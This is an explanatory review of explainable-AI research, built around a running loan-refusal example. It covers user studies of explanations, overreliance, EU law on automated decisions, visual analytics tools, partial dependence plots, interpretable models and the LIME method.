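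They tested the two properties with 17 people who had no background in computer science. Each listened to up to eight songs that a working recommender had picked for them. The recommender first found listeners with similar tastes and took artists from those listeners. It then chose songs by combining 100 decision trees, which used features such as tempo and loudness. Participants had paper sheets explaining the choices, and after each song a researcher asked them why they thought the system had recommended it.

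To reduce soundness, the researchers replaced the 100 trees in the explanation with one tree that approximated them, or with a tree that used only one feature. To reduce completeness, they showed fewer of the similar listeners and left out sheets, such as the one on the overall process. They scored each participant's mental model (the internal picture that lets a person predict a system's behaviour) by subtracting incorrect statements from correct ones and rescaling the result to 0–10.

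The researchers expected medium soundness and medium completeness to work best, but most participants given that combination scored near the bottom. Three of the four highest scorers had the most sound and most complete explanations. High soundness with low completeness produced some of the worst mental models. Low soundness with high completeness produced the second-highest average understanding, but also the three lowest trust ratings. One participant in that group did not understand why the explanation kept mentioning loudness but never energy.

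Completeness seemed to matter more than soundness for understanding. Participants with highly complete explanations named an average of 5.5 correct features and 4.6 incorrect ones, while the other participants named 4.3 correct and 6.3 incorrect. Each group had only four or five people, so a larger study could easily produce different averages. Participants also spent up to two hours with a researcher who kept asking them for reasons, so the study is stronger evidence that novices can use a full explanation than that they would read one at home.

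Every participant at some point assumed that the system used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, although one sheet listed all the inputs. The lender should therefore say in A's letter that it used only income, debt and district. Only two participants mentioned the system's certainty, once each, so the lender could probably leave A's approval probability of 0.38 out of the letter.

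Participants seldom used the sheet on the overall process, but half of those who referred to it described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet. Kulesza and colleagues suggest that a system could show the concrete case first and let people open a more abstract explanation. People could then receive a brief letter and still have access to a complete account, provided that the letter includes the deciding factor.

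*Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency* (Rader, Cotter and Cho, 2018) reports an online experiment on different ways of explaining Facebook's News Feed, the algorithm that determines which posts a user sees. Every explanation made participants more aware of how the system worked and helped them judge whether it was biased and whether they could control what they saw. The explanations were less helpful for judging whether the output was correct, or whether the system behaved sensibly and consistently.

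A would face the same difficulty. A full description of the loan model shows that district affects the model's decisions, which is enough to raise a question of bias. But without data on other applicants, A cannot tell whether people in flagged districts really default more often than people elsewhere with the same income and debt.

### Explanations that carry no information

"We refused your application because it did not meet our lending criteria" is phrased as a reason, but the applicant learns nothing from it. Researchers call this a placebic explanation. The idea comes from social psychology experiments in which people complied more readily with requests that included a justification, even an empty one.

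In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested whether the effect carries over to software. In a laboratory study, 30 people used a prototype that recommended food. One group received real explanations, one placebic explanations and one none. They found that placebic explanations may produce perceived trust similar to that from real ones. The groups were too small to show that the two are equally effective, but the result is a reason not to use trust ratings to decide whether an explanation is informative.

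Shymanski and colleagues ran a larger experiment that also measured what people learned. They asked 189 people in the United States to choose the ages at which imaginary individuals and couples should start claiming Social Security, the state pension. The best age depends partly on expected lifespan and marital status. After each of ten practice scenarios, everyone saw the best answer. One group of 63 received nothing more, a second received a placebic explanation, and a third received what the researchers call an actionable explanation.

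For a single person who should claim at 70, the placebic text only repeated that claiming at 70 would bring the most money in the long run. The actionable text explained that the person has a long lifespan, so waiting pays off through higher monthly payments. Participants could apply this reason to the next scenario. All groups then completed ten new scenarios without help and earned a bonus for accuracy.

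| Group | Average error in practice, in years | Average error in the test, in years |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebic explanation | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Actionable explanation | 2.95 | 2.52 |

The actionable group made smaller errors in the test than the placebic group (p = 0.0025), but the difference from the group without explanations could have been chance (p = 0.073). The actionable group also earned significantly larger bonuses than both other groups. The bonus fell by a quarter of its full value for each year of error, reaching zero at four years. According to the paper's abstract, people with actionable explanations significantly outperformed the other groups on objective measures, which is accurate for the bonus but too strong for the errors. The advantage over no explanation was also modest, at about four months, perhaps because people had already learned a lot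 from seeing the right answers.

Despite this difference, the placebic and actionable groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, although the equivalence test only just reached significance (p = 0.048). Participants' satisfaction with the agent had almost no correlation with their errors (−0.068). Their satisfaction with the practice session did correlate with errors (−0.391), as people who performed better tended to feel better prepared.

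The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, and participants learned how pensions work rather than how a particular model works. For A, this is closer to the question "how could I succeed next time" than to the question of whether the model was fair. A test of fairness would need different questions, such as the one about an identical applicant at another address.

Poor explanations can reduce people's trust in an AI system. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, gave people an image classifier that explained its individual predictions. When the explanations made little sense to humans, participants significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy, regardless of the accuracy they had observed while using it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, tested plausible but unfaithful explanations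 in a task about whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Participants tended to favour their own intuitions, and fewer of those who saw the unfaithful explanations followed the AI.

People may resist a weak explanation more easily when they can check it against their own judgement, as they can with a picture or a pop song. Few people have an intuition about the best age to claim a pension or the right weight for a district flag. This comparison is across different studies, none of which tested it directly.

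### Why people may not ask for an explanation

Putting further detail behind a link works only if people open it. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (Beretta and Rinzivillo, 2026) argues that much research on explainable AI wrongly assumes people want explanations and will use them when they are available. It applies a framework by Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein, in which people decide whether to seek information by considering whether it will help them act, how it will make them feel, and whether it will improve their understanding.

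People often misjudge all three. Someone who trusts a system because it is usually right may see no point in checking its reasons. Another person may skip a section headed "limitations" because bad news would make them anxious. After weeks of using an assistant, people may believe they already understand it and ignore an explanation that would have corrected them. People can also overestimate what an explanation will do for them. For example, they may repeatedly ask a forecasting system why it predicts a bad outcome, mistakenly believing that understanding the forecast will let them change the outcome.

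The argument comes from a position paper without new data, so it does not establish how common any of these reactions are. But it shows a weakness in "available on demand" as a requirement. If A finds the refusal painful and assumes that nothing can be done, A will not follow a link to learn about the district flag. Successful applicants have even less reason to look. If the lender also sets rates by score, this includes applicants who got a worse interest rate because of the flag. The lender should therefore put the deciding reasons in the letter itself and use the link for detail that A can do without.

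### Understanding is not the same as reliance

A's letter explains a decision that somebody else made. Many novices instead receive advice that they can take or reject, such as a warning that a review may be fake. The purpose of transparency is then to support appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, describes the usual meaning of overreliance as accepting incorrect output or delegating a decision that the person should not delegate.

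In an invented task with 100 cases and two possible answers to each, the AI is right in 80 cases. A person who rejects one of its wrong answers automatically picks the right one.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, of 80 | 70 | 76 |
| Wrong advice accepted, of 20 | 8 | 14 |
| Wrong advice rejected, of 20 | 12 | 6 |
| Correct final answers, of 100 | 70 + 12 = 82 | 76 + 6 = 82 |

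With explanations, people accepted 90 pieces of advice instead of 78. Their acceptance of correct advice rose from 87.5% to 95%, and their acceptance of wrong advice rose from 40% to 70%. Accuracy was 82% both times, so a team that measured only accuracy would conclude that the explanations had no effect. If accepting wrong advice does more harm than rejecting correct advice, as it might in medicine, the explanations made matters worse.

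*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people make better decisions with an AI. Participants judged the sentiment of reviews and answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve accuracy further. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. The study changed how researchers test explanations, because it showed that agreement with an AI is a poor measure of success. Its models predate today's chatbots, which can explain an answer in fluent prose.

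Fluent prose has not solved the problem of making AI transparent to novices. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, with 301 participants, that varied the style of a language model's explanations. It reports that longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a newer experiment with a more favourable result, tested AI advice that drew on more than one type of input. Participants received either a single combined recommendation or advice broken down by input type, with or without a written explanation. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points for combined advice and by 3.8 points for advice broken down by input type.

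However, the study found no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong advice, since their effect on whether people followed the AI did not differ measurably between the two (p = 0.387). The invented task shows how both findings can be true. If explanations raise acceptance by 5 percentage points for right and wrong advice alike, people accept four more right answers and one more wrong answer, and accuracy rises from 82% to 85%. Accuracy rises only because the AI is usually right. With an AI that was right in only half the cases, the same explanations would not improve accuracy.

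Still, in the real experiment, explanations did not measurably reduce how often people corrected wrong advice, but breaking the advice into parts did. On this evidence, written explanations can help modestly when a system is generally accurate, but they do not protect people against its errors.

Some people also accept too little AI advice. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which those who overestimated their competence tended to reject AI recommendations they should have accepted. A persuasive explanation could improve their results but would worsen those of people who already accept too much advice. Averaging the results of both groups could therefore show no effect.

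The fake-review study shows how a test can fail to measure overreliance. Naveed and colleagues had online shoppers compare the language model's written explanations with highlighted words for six reviews, and kept the 166 participants who passed attention checks. The written explanations did better on understandability, satisfaction, perceived trust, persuasiveness and support for decisions. But the language model had classified every review in the test correctly, so participants never saw a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer. The advantage in persuasiveness could just as easily be a danger as a benefit.

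*Show me the evidence* describes two main approaches to reducing overreliance. One is to improve people's understanding of the system and its reliability, through explanations or statements of its certainty. The other is to make people consider the evidence for themselves, for instance by requiring them to think about a case before they accept the AI's answer. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, explanations can support this second approach too. It reports work in which people made better decisions about what to delegate when explanations showed them how the model's reasoning differed from their own.

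A test of reliance needs to include cases in which the AI is wrong, and the team should report acceptance of right and wrong advice separately. The team should also test understanding separately from reliance, because someone can predict a model's output perfectly and still not know when it is wrong.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, the lender's designers must take data protection law into account when they decide what A's letter says. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to access their personal data. If a solely automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

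The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Austrian phone-contract case. The company must describe the procedure and principles that it actually applied. A placebic letter would fail this standard, and so would an explanation that matches what applicants expect but not what the model did, even if every applicant found it clear.

The court ruled that a company that believes the information contains trade secrets, or other people's protected data, must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The lender therefore cannot refuse to mention the district flag simply by claiming that its model is confidential.

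The ruling does not rule out counterfactual explanations, but the court did not hold that any single one is enough. The debt sentence alone would not tell A that the model used their address, so it is probably insufficient.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk systems. It applies if a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of that decision. The article would still apply to the lender if the credit analyst signed each refusal, because the decisions would still be based on the system's output. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

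A probably cannot use Article 86 yet, because the Act's rules for systems like the lender's apply only from 2 December 2027. Until then, Article 15 is the main basis for A's request.

A letter that takes both the experiments and the court's ruling seriously could read as follows:

> We used only three pieces of information: your income (€34,000), your debts (€15,000) and your district. Your district counted against you. We would have approved an application with the same income and debts from a district that is not on our list. At your current address, we would approve the loan if your debts were €12,500 or less, or if your income were €39,000 or more. You can ask us to review this decision.

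A can now act on the decision or contest it, but still can't judge whether the district should carry as much weight as it does. That depends on how thousands of other borrowers repaid their loans, and the credit analyst has those records.

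## Model visualisation for data experts

The analyst has repayment records only for people the lender approved, so nobody knows whether A would have repaid. If the lender has refused most applicants from flagged districts for years, she has few repayment histories from there, and many of those belong to people whose incomes were high enough to outweigh the flag. A good chart would show her how few histories she has, but it couldn't supply the missing ones.

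Mohseni and colleagues assign two design goals to data experts, inspecting a model and choosing or tuning one. Visual analytics researchers build interactive charts for both, because someone who knows the subject can often see in a picture a problem that an overall error rate hides. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that estimated population from satellite images. Maps of its large errors showed an army base, a national laboratory and Walt Disney World, places with many signs of human activity but no registered residents.

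### From the analyst's problem to a chart

Subramonyam and Hullman (2023), in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, examined 52 papers on visualisation tools for machine learning. In about three quarters of them, the researchers worked directly with experts to find out what the tool should do. One team met regularly with six deep learning specialists for a year and made three of them co-authors.

In interviews, experts ask questions in their own terms, such as "Are we turning away good customers in the north of the city?" Designers restate such a question as an abstract task on a type of data. This one might become a comparison of error rates between groups of rows in a table. A doctor who wants to know whether a diagnostic model makes more mistakes with women than with men has the same task, so designers can reuse a chart that already works for it. They then choose the graphics and interactions,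 build a prototype, and observe experts using it in a case study.

Tamara Munzner's nested model (2009) divides this work into four levels, each with its own way of failing.

| Level | In the loan example | How it can fail | A suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain problem | The analyst wants to know whether the lender turns away good customers | The designers misunderstood her problem | Interviews, and later whether she keeps using the tool |
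| Tasks and data | Compare error rates between groups of past borrowers | The task does not answer her question | Observing her as she works on her own data |
| Graphics and interaction | A bar for each group and a slider for the cut-off | She misreads the bars | A controlled experiment on speed and accuracy |
| Algorithm | Recalculate the rates when the slider moves | The bars lag behind the slider | Timing the program |

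Each level depends on the one above it, so an early mistake spoils the later work. The table contains such a mistake. The analyst cannot use error rates among past borrowers to determine whether the lender turned away good customers, because that group excludes everyone the lender refused. Testing how quickly she reads the bars would not reveal this problem.

Designers also need to know what their experts know. Subramonyam and Hullman found that few papers stated what knowledge a tool required. One paper described a user who was unfamiliar with complex modelling but had to interpret residuals (the gaps between predictions and outcomes) and parameter weights. They suggest extending frameworks such as the nested model to cover the expertise that a design assumes. Designers can also make the opposite mistake and explain what experts already know. Mohseni and colleagues cite a study by Coppers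 and colleagues in which professional translators preferred a system with explanations when these added to what they already knew. A panel showing the analyst that debt lowers a credit score would be of little use to her.

### What the analyst needs from the display

Suppose the lender tests two models on 1,000 past borrowers and counts how often each correctly predicts repayment or default. The figures are invented.

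| Correct predictions | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 800 borrowers in unflagged districts | 720 (90%) | 704 (88%) |
| 200 borrowers in flagged districts | 140 (70%) | 154 (77%) |
| All 1,000 borrowers | 860 (86.0%) | 858 (85.8%) |

If the analyst saw only the bottom row, she would choose Model 1 or call the result a tie. The rows above it show that Model 1 is much worse for borrowers in flagged districts. She therefore needs an overview that lets her move to the details, down to single cases, and a way to compare subgroups and models side by side. Hohman and colleagues report that many experts keep a collection of familiar cases and test each new model on them. Her collection might include a few borrowers whose defaults surprised everybody.

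The reasons for a model's predictions can also differ between subgroups. *SUBPLEX* (2020) presents a visual analytics system, developed iteratively with machine learning researchers, for comparing explanations across subpopulations. The analyst could use such a system to check whether debt drives most refusals in one district and income in another, which an average over all applicants would hide.

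The display also has to show uncertainty. With only 200 borrowers, a rate of 70% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, so the analyst may wonder whether Model 2's seven-point lead is luck. Both models were tested on the same borrowers, however, so she can look at the cases on which they disagreed, which a chart of percentages alone would not show. Suppose there were 30 such cases, and Model 2 was right in 22 of them. If the models were equally good on those cases, a split at least that uneven in either direction would occur less than 2% of the time.

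Each prediction has its own uncertainty. A chart of decisions shows an applicant with an approval probability of 0.49 and one with 0.05 as refusals, although a small change in income might help the first but not the second.

Other questions need several charts at once. In a display with linked views, selecting the 60 flagged borrowers whom Model 1 got wrong would highlight the same people in a plot of income against debt. The analyst might then notice that most are self-employed with irregular incomes. Hohman and colleagues warn that many tools combine so many linked charts that users can feel overwhelmed, and recommend involving interface designers in deciding which views come first.

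Finally, she should be able to change an input or a setting on the screen and see the result at once, which researchers call direct manipulation. If she lowers the cut-off from 0 to −0.5, A is approved, as is every refused applicant with a score at or above A's. The display can count these extra approvals immediately, but it should mark their estimated defaults on the chart as unreliable if the lender has always refused such people.

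### Partial dependence

To judge how much the model relies on district, the analyst can use a partial dependence plot. The partial dependence of a model on a feature is the average prediction when that feature has one fixed value in every case and all other features keep their observed values. For a feature j fixed at a value v:

PD(v) = (1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ with feature j set to v)

Here f is the model, xᵢ is the i-th case and n is the number of cases. The following table works this out for the district flag in the original loan formula, showing the approval probabilities for A and two other applicants with the flag at 0 and then at 1.

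| Applicant | Income | Debt | Flag set to 0 | Flag set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| B | 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| C | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Mean | | | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The flag lowers the average approval probability from 0.60 to 0.40. For a numerical feature such as debt, a program repeats the calculation at many values and joins the averages into a curve. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it works just as well for a neural network.

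The average hides differences between applicants. At the lender's cut-off of 0.5, the flag changes the decision only for A, because B would get the loan and C would not, whatever their districts. If a model's output rose with some feature for half the applicants and fell by the same amount for the other half, the curve would be flat, and the analyst might conclude the feature did not matter. Drawing each applicant's line behind the average would prevent this mistake.

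Correlated features cause another problem. Suppose A and C live in flagged districts, B does not, and people in flagged districts have lower incomes and more debt. The model's average prediction for A and C at their real addresses is 0.30, and its prediction for B is 0.80, a gap of 0.50. The partial dependence plot shows a drop of only 0.20 because it compares the same three people with and without the flag. It therefore shows the effect of the flag alone and understates the overall difference in predictions between the two kinds of district.

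The calculation also creates applicants who may not exist. It gives B a flagged address, although perhaps nobody in those districts has B's income and so little debt. The loan formula subtracts 0.9 from everyone with a flag, so its output for this imaginary person is predictable. A neural network trained without any such examples could return almost anything, and the average would include that output without any warning.

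A third problem arises when two columns contain the same information. If the training data included both the flag and a copy of it under another name, training could split the weight of −0.9 into two weights of −0.45. The plot for each column would then show only about half the effect of district.

People can easily misread even an accurate plot that someone else made. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani et al., 2025) describes engineers who hand over a ranking of influential variables or a partial dependence plot and believe they have explained the model. The decision-makers who receive it want to know about causes, such as how a feasible intervention would change the prediction. The drop from 0.60 to 0.40 shows how the model treats a column in a table, but it is not evidence that moving into a flagged district makes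 people less likely to repay.

### Prospector, the What-If Tool and explAIner

*Interacting with Predictions* (Krause, Perer and Ng, 2016) introduced Prospector, a tool built around partial dependence. It takes a trained model and a set of cases. The user inspects how a feature affects predictions overall, then selects a single case, edits its values and sees how the prediction changes. If the lender's analyst loaded A's application and gradually lowered the debt, she would find by hand the counterfactual that an optimisation method calculates, and see how the prediction changes along the way.

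A visualisation tool such as Prospector treats the model as a black box, so the user learns nothing about its internal workings, which is usually acceptable for a data expert. Krause, Perer and Bertini (2016) argue in *Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models* that people can understand a model's reasoning by examining its inputs and outputs, without giving up predictive power for a simpler model. Prospector was evaluated in a case study with a team of data scientists who were improving models that detect the onset of diabetes from electronic medical records.

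Google's What-If Tool takes a dataset and a model or other function that returns predictions. The user can edit a case and rerun it, find the most similar case with a different outcome, or move the cut-off for one group or for all. The tool then updates the predictions and performance figures. Setting A's flag to 0 would raise the approval probability from 0.38 to 0.60. The analyst could then move the cut-off and compare mistaken approvals and refusals among past borrowers in flagged and unflagged districts. This makes the tool better suited than Prospector to choosing a cut-off.

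A data expert might need help getting started with the What-If Tool. Schuler (2025), in *A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis*, notes that the tool is flexible but that connecting it to a model requires programming. The What-If Tool runs inside Jupyter notebooks, documents that mix code and charts, or TensorBoard, Google's display for monitoring models during and after training.

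Spinner and colleagues' explAIner also works within TensorBoard but is designed to cover more of the process. Mohseni and colleagues describe its three stages as understanding, diagnosis and refinement. The user applies explanation methods to a model, looks for faults and changes the model, then takes the revised version through the same stages again. With the loan model, the user might first learn that the flag carries a large weight. In diagnosis she might find that errors are concentrated in flagged districts. In refinement she might remove the flag, retrain the model and check whether the errors have decreased or whether income now has the same effect as the flag did.

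The credit analyst cannot carry out the third stage herself, so the tool should let her record a suspected fault in a form that the lender's data scientist can act on.

### From pictures of neural networks to tools without code

These systems grew out of a field that Hohman and colleagues reviewed in 2018, asking who visualises neural networks, what they visualise, and why, how, when and where they do it. Of the 38 representative works they list, one dates from 2005 and the rest from 2014 or later. They report that many people credit a 2014 paper by Zeiler and Fergus with making visualisation popular among machine learning researchers. Its method projected the features an image network had learned back onto pixels to show what each layer responded to, which also helped Zeiler and Fergus improve the network.

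Many early techniques produced static pictures, mostly for networks that classify images. Researchers then built interactive tools. Some let developers follow a model's error on a line chart and stop training early if the model was not learning, while others let people select groups of cases and compare how a trained network processed them. The review calls TensorBoard arguably the best-known system and finds that few other tools for developers were widely used. It also describes model users, who have some technical background but are new to neural networks and often adapt existing ones to their own field.

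A common chart from this period is a scatter plot in which each dot is a case. The network represents each case as a long list of numbers, and dimensionality reduction compresses that list to the two needed to place the dot. Dots that are close together are supposed to represent similar cases, but the arrangement depends on the method, and Hohman and colleagues point out that t-SNE, a popular one, is sensitive to its settings. An analyst who sees two clusters of borrowers should therefore check that they remain when the settings change before naming them.

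More recent tools try to remove the need for programming. Schuler's SAInT, a 2025 system for researchers and domain experts, takes a table of data and lets the user choose the inputs and the output. It trains several models, plots their errors and selects the one with the lowest error on a chosen dataset. The user can then click on any case to see a feature attribution. To explain the model as a whole, SAInT measures how much of the variation in the output each input accounts for, alone and in combination with others. Loading 100,000 cases, training a model, computing its errors and running this global analysis took under three seconds in total on an inexpensive laptop, which is fast enough for direct manipulation.

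Schuler demonstrates SAInT on records of 891 Titanic passengers. Class and sex are the main influences in the feature attributions for two of them, a 19-year-old man in third class who died and a 17-year-old woman in first class who survived. But in the global chart, sex is among the less influential inputs, probably because the program stores it as two columns, male and female. An analysis that varies these columns independently splits the influence of sex between them and includes impossible passengers who are both or neither. This is another case of the problem with correlated and duplicated columns, which SAInT's intended users may not know to look for.

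In the demonstration, Schuler uses the global chart to drop two other weak inputs, fare and the number of parents or children aboard, and trains a new model. The influence shifts to the remaining inputs, but that alone does not mean the predictions improved. A user who relied only on the chart might have removed the sex input next. SAInT also can directly compare only models with the same inputs and outputs, so the credit analyst could not directly compare the current loan model with one trained without the district flag.

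Paterakis and colleagues divide users into domain experts, data analysts and data scientists, and compile 112 questions they ask about the data, the set-up of an analysis, the learning process, the output and the model's quality. Most explanation methods address only the output, and their survey found serious gaps in what current software covers. As a broader remedy, they suggest that an agent based on a large language model could choose suitable techniques and put the results into words for each kind of user. Truss and colleagues' experiment with written explanations of charts gives this idea some support, though only from self-ratings.

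### What data scientists read into the charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether such tools help data scientists find faults in data and models. They interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work, then planted versions of these problems in a dataset from the 1994 United States census, which records whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. They gave 11 other participants the dataset, a trained model, an explanation tool, a short tutorial and a list of questions.

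Six participants used a generalised additive model, a readable model that adds up one curve per feature. The other five used SHAP, which computes how much each feature contributed to a complex model's predictions. In this case, the complex model was a large set of decision trees. The two models were almost equally accurate (0.907 and 0.904).

| Problem in the data or task | Participants who identified it, of 11 |
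|---|---|
| Some high earners' ages replaced with the average, 38 | 4 |
| A model trained on 1994 data applied to the present | 10 |
| One type of employer recorded under three names | 1 |
| Education recorded in two columns | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Only 20 errors from which to suggest improvements | 8 |

Almost everyone recognised that data from 1994 might be out of date, but they had been asked whether the model would work on current data, which was a strong hint. The replaced ages are a better test of the charts. The researchers had set the age to 38 for 10% of the high earners, so predicted income jumped at that age. The tools could display the jump, yet seven of the 11 participants did not identify the cause. The lender would create a similar fault if it filled in missing debts with the average and those applicants happened to be good customers. The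 partial dependence curve for debt would then have a spike at 0, which someone would have to recognise as a sign of a problem.

Kaur and colleagues followed this study with a survey of 197 data scientists. Across the research, few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed, and some trusted a tool because it produced visualisations and was publicly available. Participants were inclined to deploy a model even when they had noticed something suspicious about it. They did this even when shown manipulated explanations that made no sense, though more experienced participants did so less often.

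The tools still had some use, since they sometimes helped people find problems, and participants performed better with one tool than with the other. Eleven participants are too few to give reliable percentages, and they worked with somebody else's data. The credit analyst might recognise that three labels refer to the same employer because she sees them every week, but her familiarity with lending would not teach her to read an attribution chart. A tool for her needs a tutorial with practice cases that have known answers, including at least one faulty model.

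### What case studies can establish

Few studies in this field test users on tasks with right answers. All 52 papers in Subramonyam and Hullman's review used a case study or a worked scenario as evidence, and about two thirds also collected users' opinions, but only eight measured how well people performed with the tool. Many of the papers claimed that human knowledge improves machine learning, but only 19 described or quantified how an action based on the tool affected a model or its training. In 15 papers, an expert took at least one such action, and in some others the researchers did.

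The preliminary studies often involved few people, and those people were often unlike the intended users. Groups ranged from two to 20 people, and in three papers the researchers served as their own experts. Half of the papers consulted machine learning experts at this stage, whereas only five consulted domain experts and two consulted data analysts. Several teams asked the same experts to help design a tool and then to evaluate it. These experts already know what the charts are for and may like a tool that follows their advice, so their success with it is weak evidence of how well it would work for analysts elsewhere.

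Subramonyam and Hullman compare a successful case study to an existence proof. It shows that a tool helped once, usually in one to three chosen examples, but not that it helps on average. To show an average benefit, researchers would need many cases and a comparison with what experts do without the tool. The evidence is weaker still because many papers used well-known datasets, such as handwritten digits, in which researchers can easily use a new tool to "discover" a pattern that others have already reported.

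The review covers 52 of 76 eligible papers, leaves out work focused on trust and fairness, and relies mostly on a single reader for each paper. However, only eight of the 52 were performance studies, so reading errors would have to be very large to change the conclusion that such studies are uncommon.

Case studies have a good defence, which Subramonyam and Hullman partly accept, in that close work with a few experts is an established way to explore a new problem and report what was learned. A controlled experiment fixes the tasks and the versions of a tool in advance, so it cannot easily reveal that people need something else. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) describes an interview study in which ten machine learning practitioners used an explanation tool on a practical task. The researchers wanted to know which form of the tool people preferred, but participants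 often used all the forms and asked to switch between them. An experiment that assigned each person one form would have shown which form did best but missed this request. The interviews also showed that experienced practitioners struggled with background concepts, such as how common each outcome was before the details of a case were taken into account.

*Gamut* gave professional data scientists a prototype visual analytics system to find out how they work. The study found that data scientists interpret models for different reasons, adapt explanations to particular audiences, and often have to balance simplicity against completeness. Some asked to use the system in their own jobs, which is good evidence of a need but does not establish that the system leads to better models.

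Kaur and colleagues first interviewed data scientists to identify problems they actually have, then planted versions of those problems, which gave each task a right answer. The lender could do the same on a small scale by asking its analysts which faults have cost them money, planting those faults in old loan data, and giving half the analysts the new tool and the other half their usual spreadsheets.

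## Interpretability techniques for AI experts

The lender's analysts can learn to read an attribution chart, but that won't help them if its numbers are wrong about the model. The engineer has to deal with this problem first. If an explanation attributes a loan refusal to debt when the network based it on the district, she could spend weeks checking the debt records without fixing the fault.

AI experts want an accurate account of what the network has learned and will accept one that is hard to read, such as a table of 200 weights that they can sort, plot and run tests on.

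### What a true account requires

*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) lists properties that researchers measure automatically when they evaluate explanations of single predictions. Three of these properties matter most to engineers, who also need the computation to be feasible.

| Requirement | Meaning | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
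| Fidelity | The explanation matches what the model does | She repairs the wrong part of the model |
| Stability | Identical cases get identical explanations, and similar cases similar ones | A's explanation changes from "debt" to "district" when she runs the program again |
| Coverage | The explanations represent enough of the model's behaviour | She studies ten refusals and misses a fault that affects only self-employed applicants |
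| Feasible cost | The computation finishes in the time available | She can explain a handful of cases but not a year of applications |

Stefanowski's list also includes compactness, which matters more to other audiences. A compact explanation of a complex model has to leave something out, so it is usually less faithful to the model.

Stability has a cost too. An explanation method that returned "debt" for every applicant would be perfectly stable and often wrong.

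### Should the lender use a black box at all?

Lundberg and Lee (2017) observe in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. If the lender had kept its formula, the engineer could read it directly and would not have to worry about whether a separate explanation matched the model.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, made the best-known case for simple models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful, because it would then be equivalent to the original model and make it unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the lender's network on 90% of applications is wrong about the network's decision on 100 of every 1,000. Even where the decisions match, they may be based on different factors. If people in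 flagged districts tend to have more debt, a rule about debt can reproduce many of the refusals that the network based on the district.

Rudin also disputes that accuracy requires complexity. She finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on tabular data with meaningful columns, provided the columns are carefully prepared. For example, a short list of rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted whether defendants would be rearrested about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts used.

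The evidence is mixed on whether readable models are less accurate than complex ones. Alcarva's neural network ranked loan applicants clearly better than the logistic regression, but Kaur and colleagues' readable additive model, which has one curve for each input, was about as accurate as their large set of decision trees. A logistic regression is about the simplest model a lender could choose, so Alcarva's gap does not show that every readable model would do worse. The lender should try an additive model before choosing the network.

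The main reply to Rudin is that many models have no readable equivalent. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, wanted a method that works on any model partly because many of the most accurate classifiers were not interpretable. Such a method also lets an engineer compare a decision tree and a neural network in the same terms. Rudin's group has extended the interpretable approach to images with ProtoPNet, a network that compares parts of a picture with typical parts it has learned. However, Moshkovitz and colleagues know of no large language model that is interpretable by design.

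Rudin's argument is therefore strongest for A's loan, where there are three inputs and a person's finances are at stake. It is weaker for a chatbot, because the only alternative to an imperfect explanation is no explanation.

### LIME: fitting a simple model near one case

The method of making altered copies of A's application and fitting a weighted sum to the network's outputs is called LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation as the simple model g that minimises

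Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the network, z is an altered copy, and the sum runs over all copies. The squared term is the error that the simple model makes on a copy. The weight π(z) reduces the influence of copies that are far from A's application:

π(z) = exp(−distance² / σ²)

When σ is 1, a copy at a distance of 0.5 has a weight of 0.78 and a copy at a distance of 2 has a weight of 0.018, so an error on the near copy counts about 43 times as much.

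The last term, Ω(g), penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set a maximum number of features, such as ten, and make the penalty infinite for any explanation that uses more. Each feature is the presence or absence of a word in a text, or of a patch of similar pixels in a picture. These features limit what LIME can express. If a model classifies sepia photographs as "retro", no list of patches can explain why, because the sepia tone covers the whole picture.

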